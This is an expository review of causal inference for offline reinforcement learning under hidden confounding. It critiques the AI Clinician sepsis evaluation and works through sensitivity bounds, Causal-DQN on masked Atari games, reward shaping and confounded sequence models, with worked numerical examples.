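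The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than those from the trial or the log alone, and a larger trial improved them further. This is a useful result with real pupils, but the artificial bias was probably easy to correct, because removing the top half of the scores in every type of area lowers the apparent benefit of small classes by a similar amount everywhere. A linear function can capture that well.

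Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2006) had already tried extrapolating a bias from one treatment to another in *Combined Analysis of Women's Health Initiative Observational and Clinical Trial Data*. They used the trial and observational data on combined hormones to adjust observational estimates for oestrogen alone, then compared the results with a separate oestrogen trial. The adjustment assumes that women who chose oestrogen alone differed from non-users in much the same way as women who chose the combination.

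## Sepsis care: hidden bias over a sequence of decisions

The hormone studies concerned a single choice, whether to treat. In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment every few hours, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. A common test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. In its worst stage, septic shock, intravenous fluids are no longer enough to maintain blood pressure, and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still in dispute.

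### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn that balance from hospital records. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital, part of a public database called MIMIC-III, and kept 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals for the final test. The training went as follows:

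1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.
2. Sort the steps into 750 states, using 48 recorded variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
3. Sort the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
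5. Award 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and compute the policy with the highest expected total.

The researchers built 500 versions of the AI policy from different groupings of the data and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on held-out Boston patients. In the test hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The AI policy gave less fluid than the doctors, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors.

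These scores translate roughly into survival rates. A patient who survives after 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84 points. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, so the average should be about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84 = 56 points, which is close to the doctors' 56.9. By the same arithmetic, a score of 84.5 means that almost every patient would survive, which seems implausible as a result of different doses of fluids and vasopressors.

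The evaluation method is a likelier explanation. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, a form of inverse propensity weighting in which each patient's weight is the product of the weights from all the steps. They assumed that the AI policy would choose its preferred action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions 1% of the time in total. Each step at which the doctor chose differently therefore divides a patient's weight by roughly 2,400, before allowing for the doctors' own probabilities. Doctors came close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time, so few patients can have matched the policy at every step. The quartiles of the estimate, 84.3 and 87.7, are almost exactly what single survivors with 18 and 14 steps would score, so a handful of heavily weighted survivors probably determined the result.

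Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the difference between the two grew. This comparison is associational. A doctor who gave far more vasopressor than the policy recommends for a patient's recorded state may have seen that the patient was sicker than the record suggests. Such patients would die more often even if the dose was right.

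Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complain that the complexity of medical machine learning and the size of its datasets have left researchers with relatively little oversight. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that the AI Clinician needed prospective trials.

### What intensive-care records leave out

Komorowski and colleagues dealt directly with one obvious hidden cause, doctors' judgement that further treatment is futile. Doctors who make this judgement stop the vasopressors, and the patient soon dies. If the learning method doesn't account for the judgement, stopping vasopressors will look deadly. The researchers inferred the judgement from the pattern of care and removed patients who had received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. But this rule uses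 the outcome to decide which patients stay in the data, so it also removes those who died soon after their doctors stopped the drug too early. Removing them could make stopping look safer than it is.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives more examples of missing information. Doctors learn things by looking at patients and talking to them, but rarely record what they learn as coded data. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the log may omit chronic illnesses. An emergency physician told the researchers that unrecorded factors often affect both the first antibiotic treatment and the patient's outcome. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. If the heart failure also makes death more likely, late antibiotics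 will look more harmful than they are.

### Why a sequence is harder than a single choice

Errors in the estimated propensities multiply in a patient's weight over a sequence of decisions. If every estimated propensity is wrong by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction, the weight is wrong by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, after 20 decisions.

Whether the errors all go in the same direction depends on the hidden variable. Namkoong and colleagues construct an example in which the errors do all go the same way. Whether or not they are treated, half the patients are robust and will recover, and the other half are frail and will not. At each step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat the robust patients. Suppose the odds of treatment are 1.1 for a robust patient and 1/1.1 for a frail one, so doctors treat 52.4% of robust patients and 47.6% of frail ones. A patient who receives treatment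 T times in a row is then 1.1ᵀ times as likely to be robust as frail.

| Decisions | Recovery among those always treated | Recovery among those never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |

The true figure is 50% in every cell. With one decision the bias is too small to matter much, but with 20 a useless treatment looks like a cure in the log. The example also has a sampling problem, because doctors would treat only about 1.4 patients in a million at all 20 steps, and most hospitals would see no such patient.

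A hidden variable can also last from one step to the next. Undiagnosed heart failure affects how a patient responds to fluids now and four hours later, so the recorded state is not enough to predict the next one. Planning then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the hidden part of the state from the history. This is much harder to solve than an ordinary Markov decision process, even if the log comes from a perfect experiment. Treatment can also change the hidden variable. Fluids may worsen the heart failure, and doctors may notice this and take it into account when choosing later doses.

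### Allowing one confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues limit hidden confounding with a sensitivity parameter Γ. If two patients have the same recorded history but different values of the hidden variable, their odds of receiving one action over another can differ by at most a factor of Γ. The marginal sensitivity model used for hormone therapy instead compares a patient's true odds with the odds estimated from the records.

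The same doctors can therefore have a different Γ in each model. Suppose they treat two-thirds of one hidden group and one-third of another group of equal size. The odds of treatment are 2 and 1/2, which differ by a factor of 4, but each differs from the overall odds of 1 by a factor of only 2. Γ is therefore 4 in the new model and 2 in the marginal one. In the example of robust and frail patients, Γ is only 1.21 by the new definition, which is enough to produce the whole table.

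Because of such examples, Namkoong and colleagues regard off-policy evaluation as almost always open to doubt when hidden variables can affect every decision. They therefore assume that a hidden variable influenced only one decision, that the analyst knows which one, and that every other decision depended only on the recorded history. The hidden variable may still affect the patient's health throughout, as long as doctors act on it in only that one decision.

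With one binary outcome, the drug example from the first section shows how the bound works. Half of the patients received the drug, and 58% of them recovered. Nobody knows how the other half would have done on it. With Γ = 2, their odds of recovery on the drug are at least half the odds among the treated patients. Halving odds of 0.58/0.42 gives 0.69, or a recovery rate of 40.8%. The lowest possible value of treating everyone is then

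0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.494

A simpler bound, which the researchers call naive, divides every positive reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. For the drug, it gives 0.58/2 = 0.29. The log gives the same lower bound without any assumption about confounding, so assuming that Γ is at most 2 has not tightened it.

For sequences and outcomes on a continuous scale, the better bound comes from an ordinary regression with an unusual loss function:

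1. Multiply each patient's total reward by the importance weights for the decisions after the confounded one.
2. For each action available at the confounded decision, fit a model that predicts this quantity from the history up to that point. A prediction that is too high costs Γ times as much as one that is equally far too low, so the model learns pessimistic values.
3. Use the actual outcomes for the share of patients who received the action, and the pessimistic predictions for the share who did not.
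4. Reweight the result for the decisions before the confounded one, and average over the target policy's choices.

When Γ = 1, the loss is the usual squared error. Step 2 needs one regression per action at the confounded decision. A more obvious extension of earlier work would need one for every sequence of actions from that decision onwards, or 32,768 regressions instead of eight with eight actions and five steps.

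Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the intended bound if the regression model can represent it and the log covers the target policy's actions well enough. However, the method still multiplies weights. They found too few patients whose treatment resembled the target policy beyond about ten steps, while the AI Clinician's records run up to 18 steps.

### Simulated sepsis and autism

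The researchers tested the method on simulators, where they could calculate every policy's true value. Their sepsis simulator describes a patient by four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. At each of up to five steps, doctors can use any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

The main comparison is between two policies that differ only at the first step, where one gives antibiotics and the other withholds them. Both then act optimally. Giving antibiotics has the higher true value. The simulator's own randomness serves as the hidden variable that confounds the log. The simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics at the first step to patients who were about to improve by chance. With a true Γ of 5, the probabilities were 69% for these patients and 31% for the others. Ordinary evaluation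 therefore overstates the value of antibiotics.

A ranking holds at a given Γ if the better policy's lower bound is above the worse policy's upper bound. With a true Γ of 2, the ranking held at an assumed Γ of 2, while the naive bounds were too wide to separate the policies. With a true Γ of 5, the ranking held until the assumed Γ reached 5.6, while the naive bounds already overlapped at 1.75.

The second simulator models children with autism who speak very little, using data from a randomised trial. Children are randomly assigned to start with either language sessions led by a therapist or a device that generates speech. At week 12, clinicians can give the device to children who started with sessions alone. Devices are scarce, so the simulated clinicians favour children for whom they expect the device to work, based on impressions that are not in the log. The outcome is the average number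 of times a child speaks over 36 weeks.

This example compares an adaptive policy, which starts with sessions and adds the device for children who respond slowly, with a policy of using the device throughout. Confounding affects only the adaptive policy's estimate. The researchers set up two versions, one where the adaptive policy is truly worse and one where it is truly better, both with a true Γ of 2. Under ordinary evaluation, the adaptive policy looked better in both. In the first version, the new lower bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In the second, the advantage held up to Γ = 4.2.

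| Simulation | True Γ | Ranking survives up to | With the naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, immediate antibiotics better | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism, adaptive policy better | 2 | 4.2 | Already inconclusive at 2 |
| Autism, no hidden confounding | 1 | 2.78 | 1.32 |

A conclusion with a high threshold can still be unsafe. In the sepsis test, confounding exaggerated the advantage of antibiotics, and a larger apparent advantage takes a larger Γ to explain away, so the bias itself accounts for part of the 5.6 threshold. An analyst would also have to be confident that the true Γ was below 5.6 when it was 5, which leaves little margin. The simulations confounded exactly one decision, as the method assumes, so they cannot show what happens when doctors use hidden information in more than one decision.

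### When only one decision is confounded

The assumption is most believable when an expert makes an initial judgement and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues describe sepsis care this way. The decision to start antibiotics depends on the patient's appearance and medical history, and trained staff then choose later treatments from vital signs and laboratory results. The assumption is even more believable in the autism example, because the first of its two decisions is randomized.

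It poorly describes the decisions that the AI Clinician learned from. Doctors reconsider fluids and vasopressors throughout a patient's stay, and Komorowski and colleagues call the variation in sepsis treatment "extreme". Treatment would vary less between similar patients if all doctors followed one protocol. Some of the variation may reflect habit rather than hidden knowledge of the patient, and habit alone would not cause confounding. But a doctor who suspects heart failure at admission will probably still suspect it at the next dose.

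Namkoong and colleagues consider the case of two to five confounded decisions. The worst case then depends on products of unknown quantities from different steps, and the optimisation loses the convex structure that lets regression solve it. They leave this problem open.

### Hidden causes that are new at every step

Biases also do not multiply if hidden variables affect every decision but do not persist from one decision to the next. The repeated drug example in the first section met this condition, and its error grew only in proportion to the discounted number of decisions.

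Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea for processes that continue indefinitely, where a policy's value is its average reward per step in the long run. Let w(s) be the rate at which the target policy would visit recorded state s, divided by the rate at which the behaviour policy visited it. In the long run, the rate of arrivals in each state k has to match the rate of visits to it, which gives

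E[ w(s) π(a|s) / π_b(a|s,u) | s′ = k ] = w(k)

Here π is the target policy and π_b(a|s,u) is the true propensity, which depends on the hidden variable u. The log does not determine this propensity, but the marginal sensitivity model gives a range for it. The method considers every set of ratios w that satisfies the equation for some propensity in that range, and reports the lowest and highest average rewards those ratios give. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so they use an approximate search for larger problems.

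The equation requires the ratio w to be the same for every value of the hidden variable. This holds if the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step. The requirement rules out hidden variables that past treatment has changed, such as heart failure made worse by fluids. Kallus and Zhou argue that some restriction of this kind is necessary, because without one the bounds may have to widen exponentially with the number of decisions, or be infinitely wide when the process never ends.

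They also write that the condition covers a fixed trait, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, but this does not seem true in general. Suppose treatment always puts a patient in state 1 at the next step and no treatment always leads to state 0. Doctors treat frail patients 80% of the time and robust ones 20%, while the target policy treats everyone half the time. For state 1, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 among frail patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 among robust ones. A fixed trait can therefore break the condition whenever it affects how doctors treat people.

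A process with no end is also a poor model of intensive care, since patients die or go home within days. A long-run average makes more sense for managing a chronic disease or running a warehouse.

### Robust fitted Q-evaluation

In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) adapt fitted Q-evaluation to processes with a fixed number of steps and many continuous features. They assume that the next hidden variable is independent of the current state, hidden variable and action, which rules out lasting traits and hidden conditions that treatment can change. Under this assumption, any policy that uses only the recorded state can be evaluated in an ordinary Markov decision process. The only remaining obstacle is that the log gives biased estimates of how that process behaves.

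Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation averages its regression targets. The robust version finds the lowest average that is possible when each target has an unknown weight. The weights must average 1 for each state and action. With a nominal propensity e and a sensitivity parameter Γ from the marginal model, each weight lies between

e + (1 − e)/Γ and e + Γ(1 − e)

The worst case puts the highest weight on the lowest targets and the lowest weight on all the others. This has a closed form:

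robust value = m − (1 − e)(1 − 1/Γ)(m − m_low)

where m is the ordinary average and m_low is the average of the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) share of targets. With Γ = 2, for example, m_low is the average of the worst third. The penalty is zero when Γ = 1 or when doctors always choose the action, and it is larger when the results of an action vary widely.

In the repeated drug example, e is 0.5 and the ordinary average for treatment is 0.58. With Γ = 2, none of the worst third of patients recovered, so m_low is 0 and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.145. The lowest value per visit is therefore 0.435. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for always treating is at least 4.35, while ordinary fitted Q-evaluation gives 5.8. Using the best third of outcomes instead gives an upper bound of 6.85. The true total of 7.0 is just above this range because the confounding in the doctors' choices requires a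 Γ of at least 2.33, at which the upper bound reaches 7.0.

For a fixed number of steps, the method works backwards from the last one:

1. Estimate the nominal propensities from the log.
2. For each logged action at the current step, add its reward to the robust value already estimated for the next state.
3. Estimate the cutoff below which the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) share of these targets falls, for each state and action.
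4. Use the cutoff to calculate penalised targets, then fit a model that predicts them from the state and action.
5. Move back one step and repeat.

To learn a policy rather than evaluate one, the method chooses the action with the highest robust value at each state. The bounds are tight when there are two actions. They remain valid when there are more, but may be wider than necessary because the worst cases for different actions may not occur together.

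Estimating the cutoff is the difficult part, because with a large Γ the result depends on a few extreme outcomes. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction to the targets so that a small error in the cutoff affects the result only through its square, which is much smaller. They tested this on simulated data with 25 features, 5,000 samples and four decisions. At Γ = 2, the mean squared error of the estimated robust value was 0.41 with the correction and 0.69 without it. At Γ = 15, the error was 2.7 with the correction and 433 without it, and the uncorrected version chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time, compared with 0.004% for the corrected one. These errors were measured against the correct worst-case value, so they show that the algorithm computes its bounds accurately, but not whether such bounds contain the true value in practice.

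Their analysis also shows how the gap between the ordinary and robust values can grow as the sequence gets longer. In a simple model, the next value of a single recorded variable is θ times its current value plus noise. The upper limit on this gap grows in proportion to the number of steps if θ is below 1 in size, with the square of that number if θ is 1, and exponentially if θ is larger. So even hidden variables drawn afresh at each step can cause a large bias when the process amplifies small disturbances. The strength of confounding matters less, because the limit is proportional to log Γ. Raising Γ from 2 to 4 doubles the limit, but raising it from 4 to 8 increases it by only half.

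### Checking for hidden causes that last

Most assumptions about hidden variables cannot be tested from the log, but an analyst can check a consequence of assuming that they do not persist. If the assumption holds, earlier states and actions should not help predict the next state once the current recorded state and action are known. A lasting illness would often break this pattern. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure now could have different prospects if one of them had responded badly to fluids eight hours earlier.

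Komorowski and colleagues made a limited check of this kind. They compared how long patients stayed in each of the 750 states with the exponential decay that a memoryless process would produce, and found a close fit for nearly all states. The fit is weak evidence on whether earlier treatments or responses help predict a patient's next state. A failed check would not prove hidden confounding, because sorting 48 variables into 750 states discards recorded information that could also help predict later states.

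Bruns-Smith and Zhou apply their method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the database used to develop the AI Clinician, and compare ordinary and robust action values. The comparison can show which treatment recommendations would change under modest, short-lived confounding. It does not cover undiagnosed heart failure or any other unrecorded illness that lasts for the whole stay, because their central assumption rules out such lasting confounders.

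## Atari games with part of the screen hidden

The methods for sepsis records assume a limit, Γ, on how strongly hidden variables influenced the decisions. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) present a method that doesn't assume such a limit. They test it on Atari video games, where the recorded state is an image and a trained program, the demonstrator, chooses the actions instead of a doctor. The demonstrator receives the whole screen as input, while the learner receives the demonstrator's moves and scores along with images that have part of the screen hidden.

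The standard algorithm for such games is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the action value of each possible move from recent screen images. Its training resembles fitted Q-evaluation, except that the value of the next state is the value of the best action there. If the demonstrator's actions depended on information missing from the network's input, the network learns associational values, as fitted Q-evaluation does.

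### A shot that looks better than it is

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the first to reach 21 points wins. Li and colleagues hid the score and the opponent's side of the screen. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and cannot get back in time, so centre shots in the log are very successful.

Suppose the opponent is in a corner for 20% of shots, and a centre shot wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent is in a corner and 10% of the time otherwise. If the demonstrator plays centre shots only when the opponent is in a corner, 90% of the centre shots in the log win the point. A learner that always aimed for the centre would win 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of its points.

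### The worst-case Bellman equation

Li and colleagues split an action's value as the one-step causal bounds do, but at every step of a sequence:

1. With probability P(a|s), the demonstrator would have chosen a in state s anyway. For these cases, the log gives the average reward and the next states.
2. With probability 1 − P(a|s), it would have chosen another action. Nobody has observed what a would have done, so assume the lowest possible reward, r_min, and a move to the worst state.
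3. Value the next state in the same pessimistic way, assuming that the learner takes the action with the highest lower bound there.

Writing Q_low for the lower bound on the best policy's action value, and V_low(s) for the highest Q_low in state s, this gives

Q_low(s,a) = P(a|s) E[ R + γ V_low(s′) | s, a ] + (1 − P(a|s)) [ r_min + γ min V_low ]

where min V_low is the lowest V_low of any state. With γ below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution. The policy that picks the action with the highest Q_low earns at least V_low in the true environment. This guarantee requires a hidden variable that is drawn afresh at each step, and a log in which every action sometimes occurs in every state.

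In the Pong example, the lower bound for centre shots on a single point is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the demonstrator aimed for a corner the other 80% of the time and won 60% of those points, the lower bound for corner shots is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The cautious learner would therefore aim for the corners.

### A machine with two states

Suppose a factory machine is either running or broken. Operators can run it fast or slow, but once it breaks, it earns nothing and stays broken. They chose "fast" in 80% of the logged hours and "slow" in 20%, perhaps because of how the machine sounded. At either setting, the machine earned 1 every hour and kept running. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning gives both settings a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

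In the worst case, running the machine fast in an hour when the operator would have chosen "slow" earns nothing and breaks it. Writing V for the lower bound of a running machine, whose better setting is "fast":

V = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.2 × 0, so V = 0.8/0.28 = 2.86

For "slow", the bound is 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 × 2.86) = 0.71. The two settings did equally well in the log, but the method ranks the more common one clearly higher.

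The table shows the lower bound for "fast" when its share of the log and the discount factor vary.

| Share of logged hours at "fast" | One decision (γ = 0) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.08 | 49.7 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 4.74 | 8.26 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 2.86 | 3.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The lower bound includes only the rewards up to the first hour in which the operator would have chosen differently. If operators chose "fast" half the time, it includes about one reward on average, however long the machine could have kept running. The upper bound equals the ordinary value in every column, so the interval widens quickly as the horizon grows.

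### Training the network

For each logged step, the algorithm, called Causal-DQN, sets a training target for every action in the game. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Every other action gets r_min plus the discounted value of the worst state. Over many similar screens, each action's average target weights these two kinds of target by how often the demonstrator chose that action, so the method doesn't need a separate propensity model.

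Finding the worst state among all possible screens is impractical, so the algorithm samples states at random and uses the one with the lowest estimated value. The result is approximate because the sample may miss worse states. The detailed version of the algorithm lets the demonstrator play during training instead of using a fixed log, and occasionally replaces the demonstrator's move with a random one, which is not confounded.

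### Results in twelve games

In eleven games, the researchers hid the score and the remaining lives or time, and in some of them they hid more of the screen. In the twelfth, Qbert, the missing information was colour. In every game the demonstrator saw colour images and had a memory of earlier frames, while the main learners saw only the last four frames in greyscale.

Two ordinary DQNs, one with a memory, learned from the demonstrator's play. A third learned from its own play on the masked screen. All learners trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five training runs. The table omits the DQN with a memory, which did about as badly as the other two.

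| Game | Hidden besides score, lives or time | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | – | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | – | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | Right half of the arena | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | – | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| ChopperCommand | Radar map | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | Gopher's tunnel | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
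| KungFuMaster | – | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| MsPacman | – | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | Opponent's side | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | Colour only | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | Part of the background | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | – | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Causal-DQN's scores averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's, compared with 0.13 or less for each ordinary DQN. It beat the demonstrator in seven games, but only narrowly in Pong and Qbert. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator follows the gopher's movements as it tunnels. Causal-DQN could not see the tunnel, so it waited near the middle and moved only when the gopher started to dig its way out, which worked better than the demonstrator's strategy.

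With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN averaged 0.55 times the demonstrator's score and failed to beat the ordinary networks in two games. In Boxing it scored −16.9, lower than every ordinary network, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the arena, which the mask hid. When the researchers hid the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix it scored 586, compared with 662 for the ordinary DQN with a memory. Li and colleagues suggest that this demonstrator often had several equally good moves, which a network that always picks a single best move cannot represent well.

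### What the comparison leaves open

The very large improvement probably doesn't come mainly from correcting for confounding. A network whose only fault was overrating centre shots in Pong would still return the ball and win some points, but the ordinary networks lost almost every point, as random play does. In Breakout, the mask hid only the score and remaining lives, and the network trained on the demonstrator's play scored 1.2, below the 1.7 that random play earns. The published comparisons don't include an ordinary DQN trained on the same demonstrator's unmasked screens, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the mask.

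Another likely cause is that a network trained on an expert's play gets few examples of bad moves and can easily overestimate their value. A million steps is also a short training run. The researchers report that the DQN learning from its own play usually starts to improve after about three million steps.

The worst-case equation suggests a simple explanation for Causal-DQN's success. Let w be the value in the worst case, r_min + γ min V_low. Rearranging the equation gives

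Q_low(s,a) = w + P(a|s) × (logged value of a − w)

A single move in an Atari game rarely changes the logged value much, so the action with the highest bound will often be the one with the highest frequency P(a|s). The learner then does roughly what the demonstrator most often did on similar-looking screens, which is close to imitation, a method that doesn't use the rewards. The two failures also fit this account, since imitation would struggle if the mask hid the fighting or if the demonstrator split its choices among several good moves. An imitation-only baseline would have been useful, but the paper does not include one.

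### Are masked screens like missing hospital records?

With the masks, as in human records, an expert acts on information that the log lacks. Researchers can also measure the learned policy's true performance in the games, which they cannot do from hospital records alone. But Li and colleagues chose the masks so that a good policy would still exist without the hidden information. Doctors cannot choose what their records leave out, and sometimes the missing information is essential.

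Pong also violates the method's central assumption that the hidden variable is drawn independently at each step. The opponent's paddle moves from its previous position, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover this test. A high score shows only that the bounds ranked the actions well enough, not that they were correct or tight.

The demonstrators were also strong players, so copying their most common move is a good strategy. Doctors' choices vary more. The AI Clinician's records had 25 possible dose combinations, and where no combination is very common, the bounds on a policy's value over a long stay would be almost uninformative.

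Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that training on more confounded data will not improve performance, and they mention robots trained on internet videos and language models trained on human preferences. The theory supports part of this, since the error from confounding does not shrink as the log grows. The Atari experiments use small networks and short training runs, so they are not evidence about training at scale. *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, considers datasets where an expert acted on exact measurements but the learner gets blurry images. Existing methods do far worse with the images than with the measurements, though some of that drop may be due to the difficulty of learning from images.

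### Reward shaping from an upper bound

Loose bounds are more useful when the learner can also act, because it can correct its own mistakes. Bareinboim and colleagues call this setting causal offline-to-online learning. One way to use a log here is reward shaping, which gives the learner extra rewards for reaching promising states. If φ(s) is a score for how promising state s is, called its potential, the shaped reward is

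r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the first and last potentials. The first is the same for every policy and the last is set to zero, so shaping does not change which policy is best. A bad potential can still slow learning.

The true value of each state would make a good potential. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use an upper bound on it instead. They get this bound by replacing the lowest reward and worst next state in the worst-case equation with the highest reward and best next state. With several logs, they use the lowest upper bound for each state.

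In one example, a robot walking down a corridor needs to take a step of a certain size to regain its balance. The demonstrators could sense the right size, but the robot cannot.

| Source of the potential | Robot unstable | Robot stable |
|---|---|---|
| True value for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Log of a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Log of an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Upper bound from both logs | 9.0 | 9.5 |

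In the competent demonstrator's log, being stable seems to have no advantage because the demonstrator recovered so easily. With the other log, shaping would penalise the robot for regaining its balance. The upper bounds are far too high, but the difference between them is correct, and shaping depends only on differences. Getting the correct difference is partly luck, because a valid upper bound can be looser in one state than in another, which can reverse the order of the two states.

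The proven limit on regret grows with the fifth power of the episode length for state-action pairs that the potential marks as clearly poor, and with the sixth power for the others.

The experiments used small grid worlds where wind can blow the learner off course, sometimes into lava. One demonstrator could sense the wind and took a dangerous route only when the air was still. Potentials taken directly from the logged values drew the learner towards that route and slowed it down, while the causal upper bound led it to the safe route sooner. In an empty grid without lava, the causal bound had no advantage over the other potentials. All the shaped learners beat an unshaped one, but this comparison is less informative because the unshaped algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and these grids have negative rewards.

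### Posterior sampling within causal bounds

Another option is to use the log to rule out some models of the environment before the learner starts. *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) does this with posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to sequences. At the start of each episode, the learner samples a model, which is a complete set of rewards and transition probabilities, from its current distribution. It follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends, then updates the distribution with what happened.

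The new version first computes causal bounds on every reward and transition probability, and gives zero probability to any model outside them. The bounds on a transition probability are 1 − P(a|s) wide. Across the K actions in a state, these widths add up to K − 1, so a single log can't give tight bounds for every action.

Logs from people with different habits can rule out an action, which a single log with a hidden context can never do. Suppose hospital A gives drug 1 to 95% of its patients and 80% of those recover, while hospital B gives drug 0 to 95% of similar patients and 40% of those recover. From A's log, drug 1's recovery rate is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. From B's log, drug 0's recovery rate is at most 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.43, which rules out drug 0. The difficulty is that one of the hospitals must have used the worse drug for nearly everyone.

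Azizi and colleagues ran simulations in three small environments with 50,000 logged transitions per dataset. Using bounds from one log reduced early regret compared with learning without logged data. Adding a second log helped more when its actions differed from those in the first than when both logs came from good policies. In one environment, two contrasting logs were enough to find the best policy before any exploration. The method needs large logs because it treats the estimated bounds as exact. It also assumes that a new value of the hidden variable is drawn at each step.

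These bounds also need a finite set of actions. If a dose can take any value, the probability of one exact dose is zero and the bounds are uninformative. Extending the approach to continuous control, the subject of *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), therefore requires more than these bounds.

### Sequence models that learn from their own guesses

Some agents imitate an expert instead of estimating action values. A sequence model, such as a language model, can do this by learning to predict what comes next in a record of actions and observations, then carrying out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail when the expert had information the model lacks.

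In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize, so every box opened in the log contains it. A model trained on the log can perfectly predict what the expert finds once it sees which box the expert chose, because that choice reveals where the prize is. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random but still predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

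Let θ be what the expert knew. A model that treats its own action a as if the expert had chosen it updates its probabilities for θ after seeing the outcome o by

P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ,a)

The middle factor is the mistake, because the model's choice did not depend on θ. If the model treats its action as an intervention, that factor disappears:

P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ,a)

The error can also grow as the model acts. Ortega and colleagues consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%. Each further failure on arm 3 doubles the odds that it is the best, because treating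 the pull as the expert's multiplies the odds by six, while the failure divides them by only three.

The researchers show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of update. Two of the runs with the mistaken update settled on a poor arm, while all three with the correct update were mostly playing the best arm by the end. The correct policy is Thompson sampling, which draws a θ from the current probabilities and then does what the expert would do if that θ were true. These six runs use the exact probabilities rather than a trained network, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure how often trained models make this mistake. The problem should be small when observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

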